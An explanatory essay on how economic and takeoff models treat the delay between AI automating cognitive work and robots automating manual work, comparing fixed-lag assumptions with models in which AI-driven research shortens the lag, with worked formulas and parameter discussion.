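# Modeling robotics progress: a fixed lag behind AI, or an output of AI-automated research

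## What the delay between cognitive and physical automation consists of

Economic writing on advanced AI often separates desk work from manual work. Many researchers expect software to do nearly everything people do at a computer before machines can lay pipe, wire a building or repair a pump. The robotics lag, D, is the number of years in between. Anyone who models an economy with advanced AI has to account for this lag. They can fix D in advance, so that robots arrive D years after AI that can do remote work, whatever else happens. Or they can assume that such AI will itself do robotics research, and use the model to calculate D.

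Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early version of the view that AI will shorten the wait for robots. Near the end of *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner grants that robotics "might take longer to figure out by default", but argues that once models can automate AI research, the automated engineers will solve whatever still stands in the way of automating everything else. "By default" here means at the pace of human researchers, and Aschenbrenner doesn't expect robotics to stay at that pace.

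*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, a set of slides by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), opens with this passage and turns it into a question for a growth model. Their answer depends on how strongly each advance contributes to the next and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Few people have made such estimates for particular technologies. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought hard about how good AI might become but much less about how difficult any given invention is. It proposes defining one technology concretely, stating what AI workforce is available, and estimating how long that workforce would need. For robots, defining the technology is already difficult.

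### Where desk work ends and manual work begins

Cognitive automation here means AI doing the work a person could do remotely at a computer, and doing it at a competitive cost. It arrives T years from now. The definition includes cost because an AI that matches an accountant but costs ten times the accountant's wage will replace very few accountants.

Physical automation means machines doing the manual work people now do, at competitive cost and in sufficient numbers. The machines need not look like people. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), many early robots are humanoid because today's equipment suits human bodies, but later designs drop that constraint. The robotics lag is the time from T to physical automation.

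Forethought, a research organization, gives several reasons to expect physical automation to lag behind cognitive automation. The cognitive tasks in key fields such as AI research are less varied than physical tasks. People also leave a large record of how they do cognitive tasks, in documents and meeting notes, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Finally, virtual work avoids the friction of the real world.

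The border between cognitive and physical work is blurry, because people already drive vehicles, run factory equipment and perform surgery remotely. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses this to argue in *The AI industrial explosion part 5* (2026) that an AI that can do essentially all remote tasks must have mastered real-time control and spatial reasoning, so it could probably learn to operate robots too. Binder concedes that one could define remote work to exclude operating machines, but doubts that technological development will follow that division.

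The disagreement over the lag is partly about which tasks count as cognitive work. Suppose two modelers agree on the year in which robots take over manual work. If one counts remote operation of machines as cognitive work and the other counts only programming and paperwork, the first will report a later date T for cognitive automation and therefore a shorter lag.

### Design lag and production lag

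The robotics lag has two parts. The design lag is the time spent learning what robots to build and how to control them. The production lag is the time spent building enough of them once good designs exist.

Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, has been through design lag and now faces mostly production lag. The journalist Timothy B. Lee describes its progress in a debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems (*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*). Ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and it was very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. The cars now work, but the company still needs years before most taxis are driverless, because factories and regulatory approvals take time.

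Software has almost no production lag, because a developer who has trained a powerful model can run many copies at once. Robots need motors, gears and staffed factories, so production would take time to catch up even if robots' abilities improved dramatically overnight, as Denain and Rivière (2026) suppose for the sake of argument in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*

Aschenbrenner's account of the delay also divides into design and production. *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, the next part of the series, lists three possible causes: solving the machine-learning problems, testing in the physical world (slower than testing in simulation), and ramping up the first production before robots can build factories themselves. The first two belong to design and the third to production. Aschenbrenner regards robotics as mainly a problem of algorithms, which is a large part of why automated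 AI researchers seem so well suited to it. Someone who thinks the hard part is building a durable hand with a sense of touch will expect less help from them.

Real delays do not always divide neatly into design and production. Lee also describes Starship, whose sidewalk robots were delivering lunches at George Mason University six years before the debate. They seemed to work, and Lee expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee is not sure why. The possible causes are poor reliability, repairs, the human labor needed for upkeep, and thin profits. Poor reliability would mean that the design is unfinished, even though the robot could already do its job. Thin profits would mean that the robot does not meet the "competitive cost" condition. Regulation does not fit well under either design or production, so a model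 with only those two parts will miss any delay that regulation causes.

The two parts can also overlap. Cotra points out that manufacturers already build humanoid robots by the thousand, and these machines may lack good software more than good hardware. If so, better software would make the existing robots useful, and some of the production would already be done. If the hardware is inadequate, as Lee thinks, factories will have to retool for new designs, and production will start from close to zero. Engineers are also doing design work now, with AI tools that fall well short of cognitive automation, and whatever they finish before T shortens the lag.

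### Different numbers for different delays

Published estimates of how long robots will take can differ by decades, but some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the estimates use different start and end points. Possible end points include the first capable robot, a million robots and the automation of most manual work, which could be many years apart.

The post *How quickly could robots scale up* assumes that robots can do physical jobs and examines how soon factories could make a billion a year. One commenter on the forum LessWrong asked whether today's robots are close to good enough for the jobs that limit robot production, or whether getting there would take humans another decade. This question concerns the design lag, which the post leaves out by assuming capable robots. Cotra's target is AI systems with mines, factories and power plants that could keep going and expand if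 every human died, which is far more demanding than a count of robots. Cotra calls this a late milestone and suggests weaker ones, such as an AI population that still depends on a thousand unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces.

| Source | Clock starts at | Clock stops at | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI industrial explosion part 5* | AI that can do essentially all remote tasks | Knowing what machines to build in place of human labor | Design lag |
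| Denain and Rivière | A leap in robot ability and demand | Yearly robot output about three years later | Production lag |
| *How quickly could robots scale up* | Robots that can do physical jobs | A billion robots a year | Production lag |
| Lee, on humanoids | A working prototype with human abilities | 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots | Production lag and some late design |
| Cotra, on self-sufficient AI | The present day | AI and robots that need no human labor | The wait until T and the whole robotics lag |

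The estimates also differ in who they assume does the work. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. Forethought assumes abundant AI labor. Because of these different assumptions, the difference between the estimates does not measure disagreement about robotics.

### Exogenous and endogenous

Economists call a quantity exogenous if the modeler sets it and nothing in the model can change it, and endogenous if the model calculates it from other quantities.

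A town planner who wants to know how many homes the town will have in ten years could assume that builders add 200 a year, or could calculate construction from rents, land prices and wages. If a large employer moves in and rents double, the calculation gives more homes, while the fixed assumption gives the same number as before. But the calculation still relies on the planner's assumption about how strongly builders respond to rents, which may be badly wrong. If the town issues exactly 200 permits a year, the fixed number is the better model.

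A fixed lag makes the robotics delay, D, exogenous. If the date of cognitive automation, T, moves five years earlier, robots also arrive five years earlier and D is unchanged. Having a thousand times as many AI researchers would not change D either. If robotics progress is endogenous, the model computes improvement in robots from research effort and investment, so a larger or more capable AI workforce can shorten the delay, and a shortage of test equipment or factories can lengthen it.

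A delay can be exogenous even when the modeler doesn't set its length directly. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) draws on the old observation in robotics that skills that come easily to people, like grasping and walking, are hard for machines. It assumes that physical tasks take much more computing to automate than cognitive ones, and that the world's computing capacity grows at a steady rate. Machines take over each kind of work once there is enough computing for it, so these assumptions determine the delay. The model doesn't include robotics research, so automating all cognitive work wouldn't make physical automation arrive any sooner.

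### Growth models, task-based models and takeoff models

A growth model is a set of equations for how much an economy produces over time. Output depends on workers, capital (machines, buildings, tools) and technology. Some of the output becomes new capital, and in many versions some of the workers do research, which improves the technology. The modeler chooses starting values and runs the equations forward. Binder (2026) objects in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that standard versions lump barristers and bricklayers together as "labor". A model with only one kind of labor can't automate barristers while bricklayers keep working, so it can't represent a robotics lag.

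Task-based models fix this by dividing work into tasks and specifying whether a person or a machine does each one. The tasks usually depend on each other, so those left to people hold back the rest. For example, perfect blueprints don't produce a house if nobody can lay the bricks. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from Epoch AI, works this way, although it represents the dependence between human and AI labor with a single constant number, a simplification noted in its documentation. The framework in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) separates human physical labor from human cognitive work but leaves physical labor out of its future scenarios, so those scenarios in effect have no robotics lag.

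A takeoff model tracks AI capabilities, and in particular how fast they improve once AI does AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the central feedback loop, in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. Limits on computing power or data may slow this loop. It can run without robots because AI researchers work on computers, so takeoff models can cover software in detail while leaving out the physical world. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes extending its model to several research sectors and names software, hardware and data, but not robotics.

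The categories overlap. GATE is a task-based growth model, but it also includes AI speeding up AI research, so the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) discusses it alongside earlier takeoff models.

### What the lag controls

The length of the lag matters in all of these models because people are the one input to production that factories cannot make. A company can buy more excavators, but they stand idle without operators, which is why rich economies do not put all their output into new machines. Once robots can do manual work, the economy can manufacture its workforce, and output can grow without waiting for more people. The robotics lag determines when this becomes possible. Until then, the scarcity of manual workers supports wages for the work that machines cannot yet do.

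Output can still grow during the delay. Forethought describes an interim phase in which AI directs human manual workers, advising each of them in real time and reorganizing whole factories, while people who have lost desk jobs move into physical ones. This phase needs no new robots, but its gains eventually end because the number of workers and their efficiency are limited.

The limit also loosens before machines take over the last manual task. If humans must still do one task in twenty, Binder argues, the workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people. That assumes the freed workers can learn the remaining task and get to where it needs doing. Lee doubts they can always get there, since a mine in Chile needs someone at that mine even if a robot does 99% of the work. The endpoint a modeler chooses for the lag therefore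 matters. On Binder's reasoning, a lag that ends when machines do most manual work already captures nearly all of the change in growth, but on Lee's, the last few percent could hold back growth for a long time.

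## Models that set the delay from outside

The simplest way to put a robotics lag into a model is to take the path of cognitive automation and move it later. If C(t) is the share of cognitive work that AI does at time t, and P(t) is the share of manual work that machines do, then

P(t) = C(t − D)

With a lag of ten years, machines do the same share of manual work in 2045 as AI did of cognitive work in 2035. If the lag is D years and AI finishes taking over cognitive work in year T, machines finish taking over manual work in year T + D.

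Modelers also fix the delay in less obvious ways. They can give robots a separate schedule, leave robots out, or rank all tasks on one scale of difficulty and assume that a trend in computing power automates them from easiest to hardest. Robotics research has no effect on the delay in any of these models, but changing the date of cognitive automation affects their results differently.

### Shifting the curve

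The shift formula moves the AI curve later without changing its shape. If AI goes from 10% to 90% of cognitive work in four years, machines also go from 10% to 90% of manual work in four years. That pace is conceivable for software, which has almost no production lag, but it would require building and installing robots for most of the world's manual work in four years. A modeler who expects a slower climb has to add a second parameter to stretch the curve.

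The formula also adds the same delay whether T is early or late. If D is 10 years, physical automation arrives in 13 years when cognitive automation takes 3, and in 25 years when it takes 15. But in the second case human engineers have had twelve more years to improve robots before the ten-year wait begins, so they should have less left to do. A fixed delay is therefore questionable even if AI doesn't speed up robotics at all.

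The uncertainties in T and D are easy to combine if the two are independent. Suppose a forecaster's standard deviation is 5 years for T and 10 years for D. The standard deviation for physical automation is then the square root of 5² + 10², or about 11 years. That is barely more than the uncertainty in D alone, so better forecasts of AI would do little to narrow the range of dates for robots. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because if unexpectedly powerful learning algorithms make AI arrive early, they may also make robots easier to control.

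### Separate schedules for robots and AI

If the robotics timeline doesn't depend on AI progress, an earlier T makes the lag longer. Suppose robots will finish taking over manual work in 30 years whatever happens to AI. The lag is then 20 years if cognitive automation takes 10 years, and 25 years if it takes 5. Under the shift formula, the same change in T would make robots finish five years sooner and leave the lag unchanged.

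*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy of 2,000 people to find out which taxes can reach the profits from AI, especially when a foreign company owns it. The economy has a routine part, where workers and robots share the tasks, and a cognitive part, where the more skilled half of the workforce shares them with AI. In each part, capital starts with half the tasks and takes over more of them along a separate preset ramp.

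| | Robots | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp starts | Period 60 | Period 110 |
| Speed of the ramp | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Share of tasks before the ramp | 50% | 50% |
| Share of tasks after the ramp | About 95% | About 99% |

The ramp for robots starts earlier and rises more slowly because industrial robotics has been spreading for decades. The ramp for AI starts later, rises faster and reaches a higher level because large language models have spread recently and quickly, and they deeply affect cognitive work.

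These numbers put robots ahead of AI. One curve that fits them closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the ceiling in each period:

share(t) = 0.50 + rise × (1 − e^(−speed × (t − start)))

The rise is 0.45 for robots and 0.49 for AI. On this curve, robots complete 90% of their rise by about period 106 and AI by about period 133. An S-shaped curve centered on the two starting dates gives nearly the same periods, 104 and 132. The model's depreciation rates are typical annual ones, so a period is roughly a year and the robotics lag is about minus 27 years.

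Wossnig's reasons support an early start and a slow pace for robots, but they don't show that robots will finish first. In the model, capital does about 91% of routine tasks by period 110, when the AI ramp begins. If the AI ramp stands for the recent wave of language models, then period 110 is roughly the present, and people still do far more than 9% of manual work. Decades of experience with factory robots are also little help in predicting when a machine will be able to repair a boiler in someone's basement.

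The order of the ramps probably matters little for the conclusions about taxes, because Wossnig takes the results from the end of a 600-period simulation, long after both ramps have leveled off. The same schedules would be a poor choice for studying wages during the period when only one kind of work is automated.

This model fixes only the range of tasks that robots can do. Each period, investment shifts up to a quarter of the way toward either robots or AI computing, whichever earns the higher return, so the number of robots responds to profits. A modeler can combine the two approaches this way, setting the design lag from outside and using the model to calculate the production lag.

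### Leaving robots out

A model that covers only a few years may be able to leave out robotics. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) study what AI could do to the US economy by 2030. They divide jobs into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62.4% of workers, and all other occupations, such as construction worker and electrician. In their model, AI can take over or assist with tasks only in the first group. They say they stop at 2030 mainly because they do not allow for rapid advances in robotics.

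The model uses official occupational groups to separate cognitive from physical work, so the split is inexact. It counts healthcare practitioners, including nurses and surgeons, as cognitive workers. Turning a patient in bed is therefore cognitive work when a nurse does it but not when a hospital orderly does. The model also assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all work in the cognitive group, including its physical tasks.

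Korinek and colleagues present three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. The scenarios differ in how many tasks AI can do, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. In the extreme scenario, AI can do 50% of the economy's tasks by 2030 and people use it 60% of the time those tasks come up, so AI is involved in 30% of all work.

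| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work involving AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
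| Stock of ideas, compared with no AI | +0.07% | +0.20% | +0.61% |

When office work gets cheaper and manual work doesn't, the economy needs more of both. Displaced office workers are slow to retrain as electricians, so in the extreme scenario pay outside the cognitive occupations ends up a third higher than it would have been. That would be a strong reason to develop and buy robots in a real economy, but employers in this model have none to buy.

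The shift formula gives a rough estimate of how much the omission matters by 2030 for a given lag D. In the extreme scenario, AI is involved in about 2% of cognitive work in mid-2026 and 48% at the start of 2030. If manual work followed the same path 3.5 years later, machines would have reached only about 2% of it by the start of 2030, and leaving robots out would hardly change the results. With a two-year lag the figure would be about 12%, and with no lag 48%. The omission is therefore safe for anyone who expects a lag of about four years or more. If the same model were run to 2040, the omission would be safe only with a lag of more than 13 years, which is a much more contentious assumption.

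Korinek and colleagues also find that AI does little for growth by speeding up research. By 2030 this channel adds well under 1% to labor productivity in all three scenarios. Their explanation is that research "remains bottlenecked by physical tasks". This might look like evidence that AI can't do much for robotics either, but the result depends heavily on how they model research. With their parameter values, the equation is

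growth rate of ideas = ν × R / A^2.86

R is the amount of research, A is the stock of existing ideas, and ν is a constant. The exponent 2.86 makes further progress harder as ideas accumulate. The share of GDP spent on research follows a preset path, so when AI raises GDP by 32%, R also rises by 32%. If R stayed 32% higher, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10% larger, but this would take decades. By 2030 the gain is only 0.6%.

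In this calculation, research uses the same mix of goods and services as the rest of the economy, so the shortage of manual labor limits research as much as it limits GDP. But some research fields may need much less manual work than the economy as a whole. In those fields, AI could increase research effort by far more than the 32% in the extreme scenario.

This model also limits new ideas to making people more productive at the tasks they already do. The scenario fixes in advance which tasks AI can take over, so even a hundredfold increase in research wouldn't produce robots that could take over more. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out important feedback between research and automation and that their innovation effects are probably a lower bound. So we can't use their finding to estimate how much AI could shorten the robotics lag.

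### The brain's share of manual work

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) used the influential Full Takeoff Model to estimate the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. The median estimate was about three years. The paper defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the human brain does. The definition therefore covers part of a manual job, such as a plumber making sense of what they see, but excludes the physical work.

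If a robotics lag D is added to this model, it should be shorter than in a model that starts the lag when AI can do office work. By the time AI can do everything the human brain does in manual jobs, it can presumably also do much of the work of controlling a robot, so the remaining work is mostly on the body. Using the same lag in both models would count the time needed to develop control software twice.

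The Full Takeoff Model can't calculate how much longer robotics will take because it has no equation for better robots. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, one for goods and services, one for hardware (computer chip) research and one for software research. AI can speed up progress in chips and algorithms, but the general level of technology follows a path set outside the model.

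Davidson's simulation includes a small allowance for practical delays. AI can "readily" automate a task if organizations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could make them within a year. Beyond that, the simulation leaves out the time between developing an AI system and deploying it. Davidson adjusted the results by eye to account for such lags and for sudden jumps in progress that the model can't represent. These adjustments barely changed the median, from 2.9 to 3 years, but raised the 90th percentile from 12.5 to 20 years.

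### One scale of difficulty for every task

A modeler can also put manual and cognitive tasks on a single scale. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below an automation index, which rises at a constant percentage rate set from outside the model. The baseline model concentrates on cognitive tasks, but Korinek and Suh cite Moravec's paradox to argue that limited computing holds back physical automation as well.

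On this view, the robotics lag is the time the index takes to rise from the hardest cognitive task to the hardest manual one. Korinek and Suh sketch how a modeler could represent this by giving each type of worker, such as routine cognitive or non-routine manual workers, a separate distribution of tasks along the scale. Their own analysis uses a single range of skill. They don't seem to expect a long lag, since they think advances in robotics will probably affect non-routine manual jobs much as AI affects cognitive ones.

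Korinek and Suh also allow for the possibility that society automates a task later than it could. For instance, people might insist on human judges until machines are far better judges than humans. Korinek and Suh measure this delay in units of the automation index, so its length in years depends on how fast the index grows. If people wait until the index reaches ten times the level a task requires, the wait is 11.5 years if the index grows 22% a year and about 1.7 years if it quadruples every year.

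*GATE*, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, also has a single scale, but computing power depends on how much the economy invests in it. The share of tasks that AI can do rises with the logarithm of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If going from the first new tasks to full automation takes a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, each tenfold increase automates a quarter of the tasks that were left at the start. Users can change the total increase required.

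*GATE* doesn't distinguish manual tasks from other tasks. Once AI can do a task, "digital workers" perform it, and their number depends only on the computing power assigned to them, so automating bricklaying takes chips but no robots. The economy also has ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, but no task requires a particular machine. Expanding computing or other capital quickly costs extra, which slows automation somewhat, but this cost applies to the whole economy and doesn't delay bricklaying relative to bookkeeping.

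*GATE* does not separate cognitive from manual tasks, although it describes the distinction as likely to be especially consequential, because AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world and robots may need different inputs. It gives two reasons for the omission: the distinction would make the model harder to compute, and its developers found no good measurements of the economic value of physical tasks or of how robotics turns inputs into output. *GATE* also notes that economic incentives in the model can change when tasks are automated but not the order in which this happens. Higher wages for bricklayers can speed up AI investment in general, but they can't move bricklaying ahead of any other task.

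*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* shows how much this kind of lag depends on the outside trend. In Bara's example, physical work takes ten million times as much computing as cognitive work, and computing grows at a continuous rate of 0.2, or about 22% a year. The lag is the logarithm of the gap divided by the growth rate, or ln(10^7) / 0.2 = 16.1 / 0.2 = 80.6 years. Cognitive work is automated in year 11.5 and physical work in year 92.1. If computing grew fourfold a year, the divisor would be ln(4), or 1.39, and the lag would be about 12 years. Korinek and Suh report that the computing used in leading AI systems has doubled roughly every six months, which is fourfold a year, but Bara's trend covers the whole world's computing, which would be hard to keep growing that fast. Each factor of ten in the gap adds 11.5 years to the lag at the slower growth rate and 1.7 years at the faster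 one.

### Taking the number from experience

A modeler can estimate D from how long earlier robots took. Timothy B. Lee argues from this kind of experience in a debate with Ajeya Cotra in *Asterisk* magazine. His median estimate is that AI able to sustain itself without any human labor is 50 years away. That includes the wait for cognitive automation, so it isn't an estimate of D. If cognitive automation were ten years away, the lag on Lee's estimate would be roughly 40 years for the last manual tasks, and presumably shorter for most manual work.

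Lee's main examples are Waymo's driverless taxis and Starship's delivery robots. Waymo's history shows why a convincing demonstration can be a poor guide to when a system will be finished. To go from handling 99% of cases correctly to 99.99%, Waymo had to make a hundred times fewer mistakes.

The slow spread of Starship's robots is a better argument for a fixed lag, because Lee isn't certain what caused it. A lag estimated from past delays includes the effects of unknown causes, which an equation would leave out.

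Cotra's reply about humanoid robots challenges the comparison with Waymo. If today's humanoids mainly lack software, a large number of AI researchers could speed up the part that was slow for Waymo, and the coming lag might be much shorter than past ones. Past delays are a better guide if Lee is right that the hardware falls short too.

Cotra's point that full self-sufficiency is a late milestone also matters for choosing D. Even if machines need 50 years to take over the last human job, they could be doing most manual work decades sooner.

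Lee's two examples are good evidence about how long robotics takes when people do the research. They are weaker evidence about what happens after T, because neither company had an AI workforce that could do everything its engineers did at a computer. The examples are most informative about delays that don't depend on engineering, such as regulatory decisions, which more researchers may not speed up. But Waymo's years of work on rare driving situations were largely a research problem, and expecting the same delay after T assumes that AI would not have helped. Both companies also operate vehicles among the public, where mistakes can injure strangers, so robots in closed warehouses might spread faster.

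### What a single number can and can't do

The main advantage of a fixed lag is that anyone can see it and change it. A reader who thinks ten years is too long can substitute five, and the predicted date moves five years earlier. In a model with several equations for robotics, the same reader might have to work out which of a dozen parameters made the delay so long. *GATE* found no good measurements for robotics, so a more detailed model would have to rely on several guesses where a fixed lag relies on one.

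A single assumed delay is enough for some questions. A study of office wages over the next three years can mostly rely on the assumption that robots won't take over most manual work in that time. A planner might want to know how an economy would cope with ten years in which AI does the office work and people do the manual work. The planner can model this by setting D to 10, whether or not ten years is the most likely delay.

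A fixed lag is much less useful for studying what could change the delay. The delay, D, stays the same in such a model even if a government doubles its spending on robotics research, manual wages rise by a third, or the first capable robots help build the next ones.

Modelers can work around this by choosing a different delay D for each scenario, perhaps 5 years if AI advances quickly and 20 if it advances slowly. This allows fast AI progress and fast robotics progress to go together. But to choose those numbers, the modeler has to judge how much a larger AI workforce would speed up robotics. That judgment may be sound, but readers can't check it from the two numbers alone.

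## Models in which research effort produces better robots

A judgment about how much AI would speed up robotics is easier to check if the modeler splits it into two numbers. Human-only years, H, are the time the remaining research would take at today's pace without further help from AI. The research speed-up, s, is how many times faster the research goes with AI. Dividing H by s gives the design lag:

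design lag = H / s

If robotics needs 20 more years of human-only research and AI makes that research ten times faster, the design lag is two years. The modeler then adds the production lag, because the research speedup doesn't apply to building factories.

### The division in the AI 2027 forecast

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) used this method for AI software. The forecast, which accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario of very fast AI progress, assumes that AI can do the work of the best programmers by March 2027. It then estimates how long it would take to reach superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

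| Step | Human-only years | Speed-up at start and end | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the best programmer to the best AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.3 |
| From there to an AI researcher far better than any human | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 |
| From there to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 |

These are medians, and the forecast also gives the first step a 15% chance of taking no time at all.

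AI improves during each step, so s changes along the way. Kokotajlo and Lifland let it rise exponentially from its starting value, s₁, to its final value, s₂. If it rises as the work proceeds, a step takes

H × (1/s₁ − 1/s₂) / ln(s₂/s₁)

The middle step takes 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln(10), or 0.3 years. Dividing 19 by the starting speed-up of 25 would give 0.76 years, more than twice as long.

The estimates of human-only years are very rough. The 80% range for the last step runs from 2.4 to 1 million years, and the forecast carries a disclaimer that it relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

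The speed-ups already account for scarce equipment. Kokotajlo and Lifland arrived at 25 by starting with AI researchers who work 30 times as fast as people. These researchers would have only a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought, which informal polls of researchers suggested would reduce the gain from 30 to about 7. Having 30 times as many researchers, all as good as the best human, raises it to about 26, after a deduction for blind spots that copies of one system would share. In robotics, the scarce equipment would include test robots as well as computers.

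The AI Futures Project revised the approach in December 2025. Its earlier timelines model counted only labor as an input to research. The new model adds computing power for experiments, allows the supply of computing power to grow, and tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. The median takeoff is slower than in the AI 2027 forecast, but the new model still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the old median.

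The revision also corrected the old timelines model's implicit assumption that software progress doesn't get harder. Under that assumption, permanently doubling research speed would permanently double the growth rate. With diminishing returns, the growth rate jumps and then falls again as the easier improvements run out. Dividing H by s is therefore valid only if H already includes this growing difficulty. In the table it does, which is partly why the later steps have so many human-only years.

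Both models cover AI software, so applying their method to robots means extending it. The AI Futures Project leaves out even research on computer chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrated on software because it has almost no production lag. A version for robots therefore has to model what happens when researchers have plenty of ideas but too few machines to test them on.

### The research equation

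A modeler can calculate s from the inputs to research instead of asking researchers to guess it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, do this with a standard equation from growth economics. They want to know whether AI could drive a century of technological progress in a decade, so their equation describes technology in general. For robotics it becomes

growth rate of A = a × E^λ × A^(−β)

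A is the level of robotics technology, E is research effort, and a is a constant that sets the scale. The parallelization exponent, λ, is below 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.75, a hundred times as much effort makes progress about 32 times faster. The exponent β represents diminishing returns, so a higher β means progress slows more as robots get better.

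Research effort combines thinking with physical work:

E = C^γ × P^(1−γ)

C is cognitive labor, and P is physical experiments and equipment, including the manual work of running a lab. The cognitive share, γ, is the weight on C. In this form, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, a 1% increase in C raises E by a fixed percentage, however scarce P is.

If effort stays constant, the time needed to take the technology from A₀ to A₁ is

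time = (A₁^β − A₀^β) / (a × β × E^λ)

AI changes only E in this expression, so the time is proportional to E^(−λ). Suppose AI multiplies cognitive labor by m and leaves P alone. Then E rises by a factor of m^γ, the time falls by a factor of m^(λγ), and the speed-up is

s = m^(λγ)

The exponent β and the target no longer appear in the formula, but they affect the answer through H. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's β of 2.4, each doubling of A at constant effort takes 2^2.4, or 5.3, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 years, the second takes 26. A direct estimate of H already accounts for this increasing difficulty, so a modeler who uses one should not also reduce s because of it.

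MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75 and γ = 0.7, which makes the combined exponent 0.525. Ten times as much cognitive labor then gives a speed-up of about 3.4, and a hundred times as much gives about 11. Progress that would take humans alone twenty years would take about six years with ten times the labor and a little under two with a hundred times.

Cognitive labor would probably keep growing after T. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after it matches human research effort. If cognitive labor in robotics started at today's level and grew that fast, 20 human-only years of work would take 3.4 years. 40 such years would take 4.2 years, so doubling the remaining research would add less than ten months.

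### How good the parameters are

None of these values comes from robotics. MacAskill and Moorhouse take λ and β from a study in which Nicholas Bloom and other economists examined the whole economy between 1930 and 2015. The two exponents are hard to estimate separately, because the same slowdown in progress could come from researchers duplicating work or from problems getting harder. If λ is 1, the estimate of β rises from 2.4 to 3.1.

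MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention research suggesting that about half of the apparent duplication comes from falling average ability, since the most talented people become researchers first. Average ability wouldn't fall as copies of an AI system were added, so λ could be closer to 1 for them. Older evidence suggests only that λ is above 0.5. With γ at 0.7 and a hundred times as much cognitive labor, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 increases the speed-up from 5 times to 25 times.

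The value of γ comes from US data in which labor makes up about 70% of spending on research and development. Labor spending is a rough measure of thinking. Some of it pays technicians to assemble prototypes and reset test rigs, and that work belongs in P until robots can do it. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI could take over some of what labs now buy from outside.

A much lower share for labor is also plausible. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses the same form of equation for AI software, with computing power in place of P. It gives labor 12% to 35% of the weight and puts the equivalent of λ between 0.8 and 1. At the midpoints of these ranges, a hundred times as much cognitive labor makes research only 2.6 times faster. METR describes its values as educated guesses, and AI companies spend unusually heavily on computers.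 Still, given METR's range, spending data for all research may be a poor guide to any one field.

In METR's own forecast, labor's share (γ) has little effect on the dates because computing power grows quickly along with automated labor. But γ matters a great deal for a robotics lab whose stock of test equipment stays the same.

### When thinking can't replace testing

Cobb-Douglas becomes hard to believe when C grows far more than P. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's parameters, a millionfold increase in thinking makes robotics research about 1,400 times faster, even if the lab has the same test robots. The lab would then do nearly four years of today's research every day.

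Testing whether a gripper can survive a million grasps takes 116 days at one grasp every ten seconds. Engineers can test ten designs side by side, and better analysis might reduce the number of designs that need testing. But each test still takes 116 days unless engineers find a faster one that wears out the parts in the same way.

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution. In the Cobb-Douglas form it is 1. Lower values mean that the inputs are poor substitutes, and *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* uses functions with a constant elasticity for research on computer chips. If the elasticity is 0.5 and today's C and P both count as 1, research effort is

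E = 1 / (γ/C + (1 − γ)/P)

With γ at 0.7 and a hundred times as much thinking, E is 1 / (0.007 + 0.3), or 3.26. Raising that to the power of 0.75 gives a speed-up of about 2.4. Even with unlimited thinking, E can't exceed 1/0.3, or 3.33, which limits the speed-up to about 2.5.

The formula works as if each project took seven months of thinking followed by three months of testing. AI can shrink the seven months to almost nothing, but the three months of testing remain, so projects finish at most 3.3 times as fast. The exponent λ then lowers that maximum to 2.5. Researchers soon have more good ideas than they can test, and additional thinkers wait for hardware.

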